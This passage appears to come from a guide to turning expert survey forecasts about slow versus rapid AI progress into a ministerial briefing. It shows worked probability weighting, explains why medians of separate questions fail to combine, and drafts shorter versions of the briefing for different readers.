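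Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the economy of 2050 mainly because they expected different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expected AI to advance at different speeds. Knowing how fast AI advances would therefore not fully resolve the disagreement. For catastrophic risk, the most informative event may be the first serious AI disaster, which the median LEAP expert thinks is more likely than not by 2050. Strict new rules soon afterwards would support the optimists, while a lack of them would support the pessimists.

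### From two scenarios to one risk

If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and w were the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%

That gives 2.8% if w is 10%, 4.4% if it is 30% and 6.8% if it is 60%. The result depends so much on the weight w that any report of it should include w.

LEAP doesn't supply a usable probability for each scenario. Wave 1 respondents estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario, which isn't a probability. Wave 8 respondents estimated when a rapid scenario would arrive, but the published summary doesn't include their answers. The best available weights come from Karger and colleagues, whose respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for 2030.

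| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

These averages don't show how widely respondents disagreed. The middle half of the economists' answers for rapid progress ranged from about 7% to 20%, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers for slow progress ranged from 16.5% to 60%. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, so its weights may also be out of date.

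The larger problem is the moderate scenario, which economists consider the most likely. Using their weights, the overall risk is 3.1% if the moderate scenario is as safe as slow progress, and 6.9% if it is as risky as rapid progress. LEAP's median expert gave 5% when no scenario was specified, which would match a moderate risk of about 6%. That is plausible, but the calculation combines the economists' weights with another group's risks.

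The writer should use the 5% in the headline, because the experts gave that answer themselves. The calculation is for a minister who thinks rapid progress is more or less likely than the experts do and wants to know how much that difference matters.

### What the medians can't support

The medians don't fit together exactly. If a writer works backwards from the overall risk to the weight on rapid progress, using only the slow and rapid scenarios, the weight comes out at 24% for 2030, 25% for 2050 and 37.5% for 2100. It should be the same each time, because all three figures refer to the same scenario. The missing moderate scenario could explain the mismatch, and so could rounding, since an overall risk of 4% by 2100 would bring the last weight down to 25%.

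Medians can fail to combine even without rounding or a missing scenario, as three invented experts show.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 1% | 5% | 1.4% |
| Expert B | 30% | 2% | 40% | 13.4% |
| Expert C | 60% | 5% | 10% | 8.0% |
| Median | 30% | 2% | 10% | 8.0% |

Combining the first three medians gives 4.4%, little more than half the true median of 8.0%. The correct order is to calculate each expert's overall risk and then take the median.

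Medians of separate questions also don't show whether the same experts expect both the gains and the catastrophe. If all ten members of a panel forecast a 10% risk of catastrophe and a life expectancy of 95 years, those are the medians. The medians are the same if five optimists forecast 1% and 105 years and five pessimists forecast 19% and 85 years, even though each half of that panel expects mostly one outcome rather than both.

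The institute could find out by linking each person's answers across the two waves. It did something similar within Wave 9, dividing each respondent's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by their estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from any cause before taking the median. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

A world with rapid AI progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways, such as how well its governments cooperate. Karger and colleagues give the same warning about their own scenarios. The forecasts therefore don't show that a policy to slow AI down would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, or that one to speed it up would add ten years to people's lives, though ministers may also read the two columns that way.

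### The briefing on one page

*If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, experts expect much longer lives but also see a 10% risk of a global catastrophe by 2100.*

| Typical expert's forecast, mid-2026 | AI is an assistant in 2030 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| US life expectancy in 2100 (now 79) | 85 | 95 |
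| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 (2.5 million in 2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| Life satisfaction worldwide in 2040 | Little change | Little change |

*Without assuming either scenario, the typical expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. Economists in another survey thought that progress between these two scenarios was the most likely (47%), followed by slow progress (39%) and rapid progress (14%). AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected since then.*

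*All the forecasts in the table are middle answers, and many experts gave much higher or lower ones. They disagree about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules in time, and about whether new treatments would reach the people who need them.*

*Review this briefing if AI can do week-long software jobs cheaply and reliably, if robots can work in any home, or if AI causes a serious disaster. The two columns describe different worlds. They do not measure what a policy to slow or speed up AI would achieve.*

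"Many experts gave much higher or lower ones" is the weakest sentence on the page. It is a safe guess, because AI researchers' answers vary widely in other surveys, but the writer should replace it with the actual shares of experts who gave such answers.

### Two shorter versions

A minister with one minute could get this:

*If AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, experts expect US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, but they see a 10% chance that AI will have caused a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity. If AI remains an assistant, their figures are 85 years and 2%. Overall they put the risk at 5%. They disagree about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules in time. These figures don't show what slowing AI down would achieve.*

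It omits the moderate scenario, the disease deaths, life satisfaction and the events to watch for. Omitting the moderate scenario matters most, because the minister may then think that 2030 must look like one of the two worlds. An adviser should be ready to supply the economists' weights.

A news reader needs something shorter:

*Experts think US life expectancy could reach 95 by 2100 if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, but in that case they also see a 10% chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity. Without assuming such rapid progress, they put that risk at 5%.*

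The first sentence contains both ends, so they remain if an editor cuts the second, though readers may then mistake 10% for the overall risk. This version also leaves out the slow scenario, the reasons for disagreement and the warning about policy. Without the slow scenario's 85 years, readers will probably attribute the whole rise from 79 to 95 to rapid progress. If there is room for one more clause, it should be "compared with 85 if AI advances slowly".
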